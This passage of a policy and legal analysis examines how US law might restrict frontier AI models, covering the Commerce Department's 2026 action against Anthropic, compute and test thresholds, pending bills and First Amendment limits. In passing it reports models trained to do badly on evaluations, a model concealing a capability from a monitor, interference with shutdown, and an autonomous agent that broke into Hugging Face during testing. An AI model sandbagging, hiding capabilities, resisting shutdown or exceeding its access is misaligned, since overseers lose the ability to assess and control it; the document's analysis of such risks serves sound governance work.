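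Companies had begun using the review by then. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra, its newest model, and called the process productive. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that the public cannot check this, because neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

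The administration has since worked on a separate accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. These measures cover how companies supervise their own models, but don't specify where the NSA's threshold lies or what happens to a model that crosses it.

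### Is this licensing without a law?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that the government now has a "de facto licensing system" in which the administration sets the standards for powerful models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public may have them, without a statute and mostly in secret. In its view, the framework is voluntary in name only because every developer knows what happened to Anthropic.

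Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for this argument. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that departed from the path in the June order, and that companies now knew this. An official in charge of export controls thus presented a power meant for dangerous exports as a reason to join a voluntary programme. The lawyers' article in Mondaq had made the point more mildly, saying that the risk of national security scrutiny could make participation nearly mandatory.

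The administration can answer that the order disclaims licensing, and that a licensing system would require every developer to apply and forbid release without approval. The public record contains one forced shutdown, one delay at the government's request and OpenAI's submission of Astra. A company that ignored the framework would not break any law. Commerce would first have to send it a letter, and a court might reject the letter if it was based on remote access.

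"De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of the pressure on the few companies that build the most powerful models, but an exaggeration for the industry as a whole. Semafor cited a Politico report that the review would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software.

#### The case for acting quickly

Case-by-case control is most useful against a danger that nobody foresaw. Commerce acted three days after the launch, when no published rule dealt with a hosted model whose safeguards had failed. It then let defenders use Mythos 5 and later lifted the restriction, both within 18 days. A rule written in advance might have covered the wrong capability or taken longer to relax.

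Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Just Security article similarly suggests that Commerce may be able to act only through private directives to individual companies unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

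The letter was quick but imprecise. Although it was formally about foreigners, every American customer also lost both models because Anthropic could not separate the two groups in time. An order that addressed the flaw directly, such as by requiring Anthropic to suspend certain cybersecurity uses until it fixed the safeguards, might have done less damage, but it is not clear that export law would have allowed Commerce to issue one.

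#### The case against private rules

Critics in Congress focused on procedure. Representative Pramila Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the department increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

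Private decisions make unequal treatment hard to detect. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued to overturn the designation. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that government involvement in choosing early users could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic received a binding order ten days later, whereas OpenAI received a request.

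This does not prove retaliation. If the method Amazon's researchers found was unusually serious, Commerce had a good reason to treat Fable 5 differently. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weakness, Commerce should have restricted those models too or left Fable 5 alone. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without the technical evidence. Commerce could have published at least an outline of that evidence once Anthropic had dealt with the problem, when disclosure would have been less risky.

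The need for speed also does not explain why the framework stayed unpublished for months. There are good reasons to keep the NSA's tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the questions might reveal how the agency attacks computers. But the executive order describes only the benchmarking process as classified, not the voluntary framework. Publishing how a developer applies, how long the review takes, how officials choose partners and how a company can object would reveal very little about hacking.

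Semafor's columnist partly defended the secrecy. He thought the government was not hiding a rigorous safety test, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In his view, the review was really meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would reasonably want to keep private. This explanation is plausible and makes a sinister one less likely. But it also weakens the case for keeping the procedure secret, since a framework with so little in it would give an enemy little help.

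#### Models that nobody can switch off

The letter of 12 June worked because Anthropic ran both models on its own servers and could turn them off the same evening. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the letter would have achieved little, and Commerce might also have lost its legal authority, because the export regulations exempt software already in wide circulation.

Officials would therefore need to know about a dangerous open-weight model before its release. The 30-day review could give them that warning, but it is voluntary, so a developer can publish weights without telling anyone. The administration also largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

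## How a statute could define a sensitive AI capability

A law that restricted dangerous models before their release would have to define the models it covered. Its drafters could set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They could choose a score on a named test or describe what a dangerous model can do. They could also designate the developers that must comply, whatever their models can do. The definition matters most for born-classified status, because developers would have to apply it themselves.

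### Training compute

The usual limit is 10^26 operations. It appears in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on oversight of frontier developers, and in an earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed the limit. For an ordinary language model, the number of operations is about six times the number of weights the model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in the training text. A model that uses 500 billion weights and trains on 30 trillion fragments needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit. If the developer then used another 2 × 10^25 operations to refine the model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the FRONTIER Act would cover the model, because it counts later training as well as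 the original run. Outsiders can make the same estimate only if they know the sizes of the model and its training data, which developers often don't disclose.

A compute limit becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A law with a limit of 10^26 operations would then not cover it.

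Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the limit at least every two years, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but could only raise it. That would help if large models turned out to be harmless. But efficiency gains make it more likely that small models will become dangerous, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The 2024 bill left every change to Congress and had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes at least every two years, based on what models could do.

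A third bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), measures compute by its cost, covering systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud-computing prices. If those prices halve, a developer can use twice as many operations before reaching the limit. However, the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year, and nothing in the bill stops it from lowering the figure.

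Compute limits also don't measure some of what makes a model capable. A developer can have a large model write training text for a small one, and the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the computation used to write that text. Customers can also get better results from an unchanged model by giving it more time and better tools. And many models above the limit will be no use to an attacker. Crossing 10^26 operations is therefore a fairly good reason to test a model but weak evidence that it is dangerous.

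### A score on a named test

A test measures the ability more directly, and anyone with the model and the test can run it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. A model first completed the whole attack in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, the Institute had seen success in 6 of 10 attempts.

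A law based on this test would still have to specify how often a model must succeed. The April result would trigger the restriction if one complete attack were enough, but only the May result would if the law required success in half the runs. The difference between the two results may partly be luck. If the true success rate had not changed, two sets of ten runs with nine successes in total would still differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

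Small samples cause errors whether the statute's threshold is one success or success in half of attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten runs and so being missed under the one-success threshold. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts would wrongly meet the 50% threshold in about 15% of ten-run tests. More runs would reduce both errors, but long attacks are expensive to simulate.

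The result also depends on who runs the test. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can give the model fewer tools or less time, or train it to do badly on tasks that resemble the test. Keeping the test secret, as the June 2026 executive order does with its classified threshold, makes this harder. But a secret test cannot support automatic status, because a developer cannot obey a rule if it is not allowed to know what triggers it.

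A law that names a fixed test also restricts more models as the industry improves, unlike a compute limit, which misses more of the dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Once nearly every new model completes the 32 steps, the law restricts nearly all of them, because the test no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

The 2024 bill would have left the test to an official, who would have had a year to design an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The official would have had to compare each model with a baseline of what a person could do without access to a covered model. This comparison is sensible, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little risk, but it requires experiments on people working without the model, which take longer than running the model repeatedly.

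### A description of what the model can do

Congress could instead define the danger in the statute without specifying tests for it. The FRONTIER Act does this in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

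A description like this can stay useful for years because it does not depend on any particular test or training method, but few people can tell whether a model meets it. The Institute's 32-step result is evidence about the second kind of risk, but it does not show that the model could do $1 billion of damage. That would depend on how well real companies defend their networks, how many attackers used the model and how quickly anyone noticed, so two competent experts could read the same test report and disagree about whether the model meets the description.

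Descriptions based on a model's purpose are easier to apply, but they don't capture what the model can do. The 2024 bill included models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry", nuclear subjects or cyber capabilities. A chemistry tutor would fit this description, and only the definition's compute limit would exclude most such products. A general-purpose model that turned out to be good at hacking would not fit, because it wasn't designed for hacking. The bill therefore needed a separate clause for general-purpose models.

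Some vagueness is tolerable in ordinary regulation because an official can look at the evidence and explain a decision. An engineer who faced prison for sharing born-classified information would need to know much more precisely what information the statute covered.

### Designating developers

A rule based on the developer's size is the easiest to apply, because a company knows its own revenue. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Developers in the higher tiers must publish safety plans and pay for outside review.

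Both conditions must hold, so a company that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would not be "large". The bill's emergency powers, however, apply to every frontier developer, whatever its size. The AI Kill Switch Act has a larger gap, because it covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous calendar year. A new company that launched its first model in January 2027 could not meet this test until January 2028.

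A developer's size is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford to comply with regulation, but not to how dangerous its models are. A small laboratory can fine-tune an existing model for hacking, and a developer that gives its model weights away may earn very little from them. The Kill Switch Act also applies only to companies that offer their systems through a hosted service or a similar mechanism, which probably excludes models released as free downloads.

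An official could instead designate a developer by name after seeing evidence about its models. The statute would then cover small companies, but only once the official had heard of them. It would also bring back the unequal treatment that followed the June export letters.

### When a capability begins to exist

Secrecy from the moment of creation works tolerably well for a nuclear weapon design because the designer knows roughly what it is. But an AI capability comes out of training rather than a deliberate design, so the developer may not know about it until someone runs the right test.

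"At creation" could mean the end of training, because the finished weights already contain whatever the model can do. The law would then protect a capability as soon as it existed, but it would also make people responsible for a secret that nobody knew about. Suppose a model finishes training in February and a tester finds in April that it can break into a network. For two months engineers would have copied secret weights to ordinary servers, discussed the model with colleagues who had no clearance and perhaps sold access to it. They might avoid prison if the statute punished only people who knew or had reason to believe the model was dangerous, but the disclosures would already have happened.

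The end of training also doesn't reliably mark when a model gains an ability. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model, and an earlier one may already have the ability. Sometimes a model gains an ability after training, with no change to its weights, when somebody connects it to better software tools or lets it work for longer.

If a capability's status began when it was first discovered, the law would at least bind someone who had some knowledge of it. But discovery is hard to define. An engineer may see a single successful run and think it a fluke, or a customer may find the capability before the developer does and not realise that it matters. The rule would also reward a company for not looking, as Zhang and Henderson's theory of nuclear liability does. A model could also hide the capability. The AI Kill Switch Act treats a system's concealment of a capability from a monitoring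 mechanism as an incident in its own right, though only outside structured testing.

The clearest date for secrecy to begin is first proof, when a recognised tester reports a result, because everybody knows the model's status from then on. But the discovery would be unprotected until that report, which gives up the main advantage of automatic secrecy. The rule would also resemble a case-by-case order, because secrecy would depend on the tester's decision to publish or certify a result instead of an official's decision.

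The best solution is probably to separate the duty to be careful from the duty to keep a secret. A law could require developers to secure the weights of any model above a compute limit as soon as training starts, and to test the model before release. Compute works here because the developer knows the figure in advance and a mistake only leads to some unnecessary security. The law could then delay restricting access until there is a test result.

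### How much time a restriction might buy

Judging by the Institute's figures, a restriction on the April capability would probably have been useful mainly for the first four to seven months. That is roughly how far the Institute estimated, in July 2026, that two leading open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, anyone can download it, and restricting the closed model does much less good.

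Adding the gap to the dates of the two results gives the following.

| Result on the 32-step attack | Month | Open-weight match if the gap is 4 months | Open-weight match if the gap is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First completed, in 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Completed in 6 of 10 runs | May 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 |

A restriction that began with the first result would therefore have delayed general access by about four to seven months. These dates are projections, not reports that an open-weight model completed the attack. The July estimate is consistent with them. Open-weight models that were four to seven months behind in July would have matched the best models of December 2025 to March 2026, which had not yet completed the attack.

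The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The gap on cyber tasks in general also applies to this particular attack.
- The gap stays the same after July.
- Nobody steals the restricted weights.
- The restriction covers every closed model that reaches the same level, including foreign ones.
- The developer would otherwise have released the model in April.

The last assumption is doubtful, because developers sometimes hold back dangerous models voluntarily, as Anthropic did with an earlier Mythos model that month. If a developer would have waited two months anyway, the law would have added only two to five months.

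The gap could grow or shrink instead of staying constant as assumed. Developers can train open-weight models on the answers of closed ones, so cutting off access to the closed models might slow those developers and leave more time than the July figure suggests. But once developers know that a model has completed the attack, more of them may try to match it.

Slow procedures would use up much of the time before open-weight models catch up. If the developer had released the model in April and an agency had needed six months to write a rule, the restriction would have begun in October. At the short end of the estimate, an open-weight model would have matched the ability in August. At the long end, the restriction would have been useful for one month. A review before release, like the one in the 2024 bill, avoids this loss if the developer has to wait for the result.

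### Expiry dates

These figures suggest that a restriction on access to a cyber capability should expire after about four months unless an official shows that it is still needed. The ten-year default for ordinary classified information is about 17 times as long as even the seven-month estimate. A one-year term, like that of a patent secrecy order, would exceed that estimate by five months.

The lengths of emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act happen to fit the estimate well. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days and a final order lasts another 90, for a total of 135 days, or about 4.4 months. One renewal would bring the total to 225 days, or about 7.4 months. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, so the Secretary of Commerce would have to consider whether similar models had become available.

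The bill is less clear about what the Secretary should conclude from an open-weight model. Its definition covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and help from a model that anyone can download is arguably publicly available. But a separate clause excludes information from the definition only if people can get it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. An official could use that clause to argue that help from an open-weight rival doesn't count as publicly available.

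The 2024 bill has a similar problem. Its baseline is what a person could do without any covered frontier model, and it covers open-weight models above the compute limit of 10^26 operations. A prohibition could therefore remain justified under the bill even after thousands of people had downloaded an equally capable model. If that open-weight model were below the limit, it would raise the baseline and weaken the case for the prohibition. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring officials to compare a restricted model with everything the public can obtain.

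Some restrictions may still be justified after an open-weight model catches up. A hosted model is easier to use than one that needs a rack of expensive chips, so restricting it might still keep out some less skilled attackers. But an official who relies on that argument should have to support it with evidence when the order comes up for renewal.

The information a developer might have to keep secret would need different periods of secrecy. A list of unpatched software flaws is dangerous until the software's owners fix them, which may take days or years. Details of a safeguard are sensitive for as long as the developer uses it, and test answers for as long as testers use the test. A law with a single expiry date for all model information would release some of it too early and keep the rest secret for too long.

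Short terms also create work for officials, who could soon be handling several orders at once if each new frontier model crosses the threshold and needs its own. In that case, the public would always be some months behind the most capable models, even though each restriction was short. Congress should decide whether it wants that result before it creates the power to issue these orders, because the lag would not be apparent from any single order.

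### The same discovery under each approach

In April 2026, the British institute confirmed that an American developer's model could complete a simulated attack. Suppose the developer had finished training the model in February, and an engineer had seen it complete such an attack in March.

If Congress had made advanced hacking ability born classified from the end of training, the developer would have had to treat the model as secret in February without knowing why. It would have needed cleared staff and approved computers for every large model, in case one turned out to be covered. The engineer could not have discussed the March result with an uncleared colleague. The developer could not lawfully have given the model to the British institute unless the law provided a way to share secrets with a foreign government. The test that established the capability in April might never have happened.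 If the law instead applied from the first proof of the capability, the date an American company's model became secret would have depended on a foreign agency's report.

A statutory category would have required a law and a list of tests to be in place before February. The developer could then have checked its result against the threshold and known immediately whether the law restricted its model. The April model would have been restricted if the agency required one success in ten runs, but not if it required five. The agency could also have approved the British institute as a tester in advance. But if Congress had passed the law on 1 April 2026 and given the agency a year to design its tests, as the 2024 bill did, the tests could have arrived as late as April 2027, five months after the later of the two projected dates for a matching open-weight model.

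Case-by-case orders would have restricted nothing in February or March. The developer could have tested the model freely and asked outsiders for help. An official could have acted within days of the April report, as Commerce did in June, and limited the order to hacking. The risk is that no official hears of the result. A developer that kept the March result to itself, skipped outside testing and released the model would have faced no restriction until someone else found the ability.

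For this discovery, the case-by-case order would have harmed testing the least, and it would have been fast enough if officials had known about the discovery. A law could make officials more likely to know by requiring developers to report such results, which is a much smaller burden than treating the results as secret as soon as they exist.

### What the bills would restrict

Neither the bills compared here nor OpenAI's proposal would make AI information born classified. They mostly restrict what developers do with a model, and they protect the information developers give to the government. None of them includes Mark and Scher's idea of classifying AI research itself.

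OpenAI set out its proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dated 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed his executive order. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the other measure in the table, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Like the ATOMIC Act, the bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models.

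| Proposal | What it could restrict | Who decides | How a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use of a model | Secretary of Commerce | Lapses after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary makes or renews a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation of a model and access to it | Secretary of Homeland Security | No set date |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release by developers that do not take part in testing | Energy Department runs the tests | When the developer complies |
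| 2024 Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Release of a model that fails a review | An Under Secretary of Commerce | No set date; the developer may ask for another review or appeal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release until a government evaluation is finished or its deadline passes | The developer | On completion or at the deadline |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a statutory version of what Commerce did to Anthropic in June. The Secretary could suspend all or part of a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. The harm itself apparently does not have to be imminent, which makes the power broader than its name suggests.

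The bill would let the Secretary write more precise orders than the June letter. An order could apply only to certain users, uses or ways of reaching the model, or only while a stated safeguard was missing. The Secretary could therefore issue an order limited to cybersecurity uses, which export law may not have permitted for Fable 5. Each order would have to describe the danger, list any corrective action that would remove it and state what would end the order.

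An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which a list of named models would miss. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It could stop a developer from publishing weights, but it would do little about strangers who had already downloaded them.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another export letter based on that risk would be unenforceable. Commerce might still send one on a different ground, such as a foreign military's interest in the model, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

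Under the bill, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding, and could skip advance notice if the danger was too urgent. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until a final order replaced it. A restriction as short as the 18-day controls on Anthropic's models could therefore begin and end as a provisional order without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. The developer could still ask for a hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and share the information behind the order.

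The text of 22 July also has a drafting problem. It allows the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds in subsections (l), (o) and (v) of its definitions, but the definitions have numbers, not letters. Each letter's position in the alphabet matches the number of the right paragraph, so a court would probably understand what Congress meant. The ricin case shows why it would be better to correct the references before the bill becomes law.

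The bill would require developers to publish reports on their models, including the results of tests for catastrophic risk, but would let them black out passages to protect trade secrets, safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They would have to explain the redactions, keep the blacked-out material for five years and send the full text to the Under Secretary. A developer could postpone a report if it released a model only to users bound by confidentiality for security reasons, as in a limited preview for cyber defenders.

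The developer makes the first decision about what to hide, whereas the government does in ordinary classification. Officials could challenge excessive redactions in the reports of licensed outside reviewers, and the Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The bill exempts those reviews from the Freedom of Information Act. It lets only government staff who need incident reports see them, but gives those reports no explicit exemption of their own from the Act. Final emergency orders would be public, with redactions. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, but congressional committees would receive a copy within three days.

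Most of the bill's duties depend on compute, revenue and spending. A model's capabilities matter mainly for the emergency power and for the developer's own safety plan, in which the developer chooses the capability thresholds. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, described the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do, which is not quite right for most of its duties.

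#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, limit or shut down a system after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage. A dangerous capability alone would not trigger the Act, and incidents during structured testing do not count. The Secretary therefore could not act just because a model completed the 32-step attack in the Institute's simulation.

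This exclusion might even leave out the event that preceded the bill. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. An attack on an outside company arguably falls outside a structured test, but the bill's text doesn't settle the point.

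Orders under this bill would be fairly public. The company would have to tell its users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it affected them, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress. The secrecy clause covers only non-public information that companies submit, which it exempts from federal, state and local open-records laws. It does not stop a company from publishing its own findings.

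A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force during the reconsideration. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Since the bill sets no expiry date, a shutdown could continue until the Secretary or a court ended it.

#### The two Senate bills

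The 2024 bill came closer than the others to a licensing system. A developer would have tested its model with the government's evaluation and submitted the results. An Under Secretary would then have had up to 90 days to review them and could have prohibited the model's release, including the release of its weights, if its risks remained too high. Anyone who knowingly violated the prohibition would have faced up to ten years in prison. The bill did not clearly forbid developers from releasing a model during the review, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

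The bill's secrecy provisions were short. The new office would have written procedures to protect developers' proprietary or sensitive information, and cybersecurity agencies would have set standards for guarding model weights. The bill did not specify whether a developer could publish its own test results. It required the Under Secretary to explain a prohibition to the developer but not to the public.

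The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act uses the same compute limit of 10^26 operations. It provides for classified testing and would require developers to supply materials such as weights and training data on request. Developers that refused could not release their models. The bill would therefore let the government gather secret knowledge about private models without making the models themselves secret. This resembles Anthropic's arrangement with the Energy Department to test models for nuclear risks, except that developers would be required to take part.

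#### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI wants Congress to require the government to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the staff and computers to do it. The Center could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The blueprint leaves out the hardest part of drafting such a law, which is defining "most capable". The company has an interest in keeping the final decision, but its argument for a deadline is good, because an understaffed agency could otherwise block a release by not finishing its work. With a deadline, however, a developer could release a dangerous model because the same understaffed agency had run out of time to test it.

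OpenAI favours publishing the Center's findings and the developer's response. Companies could redact their own safety reports to protect security and trade secrets, and would have to guard unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. They could also still share models with independent researchers before or during the government's review. A born-classified rule would prohibit that sharing unless every researcher had a clearance.

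#### Where the bills stand

The 2024 bill reached the Senate on 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and lapsed. The others will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, the bill would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In September Obernolte told a conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package might reach the House floor in December, Saxena reported. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws.

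Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The text of Trahan's revision had not appeared by then. Lieu wanted his bill passed before the session ended, but with so few weeks left, both bills seem more likely to return in the next Congress. Lieu will then chair the House Democratic caucus, and he is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

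## What the Constitution and administrative law allow

If Congress passed one of these bills, or a stricter law that classified AI research, developers and researchers could challenge it in court. Their main weapon would be the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. The argument has three premises:

1. The law restricts speech, and not only the use of a machine.
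2. It restricts that speech before publication or because of its content, so courts must apply a demanding test.
3. The government's reasons do not meet the test.

The challenger has to show that the law restricts speech and that the demanding test applies. The government then has to justify the restriction.

### Bans before publication

A prior restraint stops speech before it reaches an audience. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close newspapers they found malicious or scandalous. The Court said the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of press freedom was to prevent such restraints, but it allowed exceptions, such as a ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

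The Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), tested how far those exceptions go. Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to stop the newspapers from publishing. In a very short joint opinion, they repeated that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against it and found that the government had not overcome that presumption. The justices explained their reasons in separate opinions.

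The test that lawyers usually quote comes from one of those separate opinions, Justice Potter Stewart's in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Stewart could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher cite the joint opinion for these words, but only Justice Byron White joined Stewart. The test still carries more weight than most concurrences, because the government would have won if both justices had sided with it.

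The test is very hard to meet. In *New York Times v. United States*, Stewart was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents, and he still voted against it. Brennan added that nobody should take the outcome as approval of temporary restraining orders in later cases. A law that let officials delay a paper for a few weeks while they studied it would be open to the same objection.

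Most AI research would come nowhere near meeting Stewart's test. If a paper described a cheaper way to train large models, a hostile group would still have to obtain chips, train a model for months and then carry out an attack, so the damage would be neither certain nor immediate. The government would have a much better case against a paper that contained working attack code for an unrepaired flaw in hospital equipment.

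Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential the way the government had demonstrated the hydrogen bomb's in the *Progressive* case. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that claim harder to maintain. But the break-in is evidence of what agents can do when they are running, and the government would still have to connect the damage to a particular publication.

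Under a born-classified law, the government might threaten researchers with prison after they publish instead of going to court beforehand to stop them. Mark and Scher think that labelling research as classified is not itself a prior restraint, and that the restraint comes when the government enforces the label. This seems too generous to the government. If a researcher must get officials to release her paper before she may lawfully publish it, the statute works like a licence to speak, and courts sometimes let people challenge such licensing requirements without first applying for a licence. Mark and Scher also note that prosecuting a researcher may reveal more of the secret at a public trial.

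### What counts as speech

#### Research papers

First Amendment protection is clearest for papers, since courts have long protected scientific writing. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, noted that even "dry information" with no political or artistic content qualifies. Instructions are less securely protected, and the same court listed earlier rulings that denied protection to instructions for building an explosive device and for evading taxes.

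The weaker protection for commercial speech applies mainly to advertising, and a company's scientific paper is not an advertisement just because the company hopes to profit from the science. Mark and Scher's suggestion that company research may get less protection than academic research is therefore doubtful.

#### Source code

Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and another program converts it into object code, which consists of ones and zeros.

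Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program. The State Department told him he needed a licence to "export" it, which in practice covered posting it online. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that the licensing rules, which had by then moved to the Commerce Department, were an unconstitutional prior restraint. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code can also control a machine, but the majority rejected the view that any "direct functionality" removes constitutional protection.

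Judge T. G. Nelson dissented. He saw encryption code as a machine-building tool that most people want to use and very few want to read. He thought Bernstein could have argued that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is protected expression, although Mark and Scher report that it found object code unprotected. In a footnote, the judges wrote that they "express no opinion" on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and neither side had offered evidence about it. They also stressed that they were not holding all software to be expressive.

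The opinion is no longer precedent, even in the Ninth Circuit, though lawyers can still borrow its reasoning. A majority of the court's eligible judges voted to rehear the case, and the chief judge withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 by an order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999).

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. The judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. They said the code's function bears on whether the government may regulate it, but not on whether it is speech. The government would have to prove the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", although national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange. Commerce had just amended its rules, so the judges sent the case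 back without deciding whether the restriction was lawful.

#### Weights

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, but not the weights. Engineers discuss algorithms and students learn them in class, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because both are instructions for a machine.

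The comparison is reasonable, but it does not settle the matter, because *Universal v. Corley* treated object code as speech. Film studios had sued Eric Corley, who ran a hackers' magazine, for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. The judges thought a novel written in ones and zeros would deserve the same protection as one in English, and found that experienced programmers can read object code. Their test was whether the code conveys information that a person can understand.

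Weights could meet that standard in some settings. Researchers examine them to learn how a model represents ideas, and a laboratory that publishes its weights lets others check its claims. The *Bernstein* majority valued source code partly because it helped with this kind of peer review. But specialists understand only a little of what weights contain, and most people who download a model want to run it rather than study it.

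Corley still lost, because the Second Circuit held that a program's capacity to instruct a computer is not speech and that Congress had banned DeCSS only for that capacity. The judges compared the ban to one on skeleton keys, which would be "content-neutral" even if some of the keys carried a slogan. A content-neutral restriction survives if it serves a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The trial judge had also said that copies of a program spread around the world so fast that publishing it was itself dangerous, which is a common argument against open weights.

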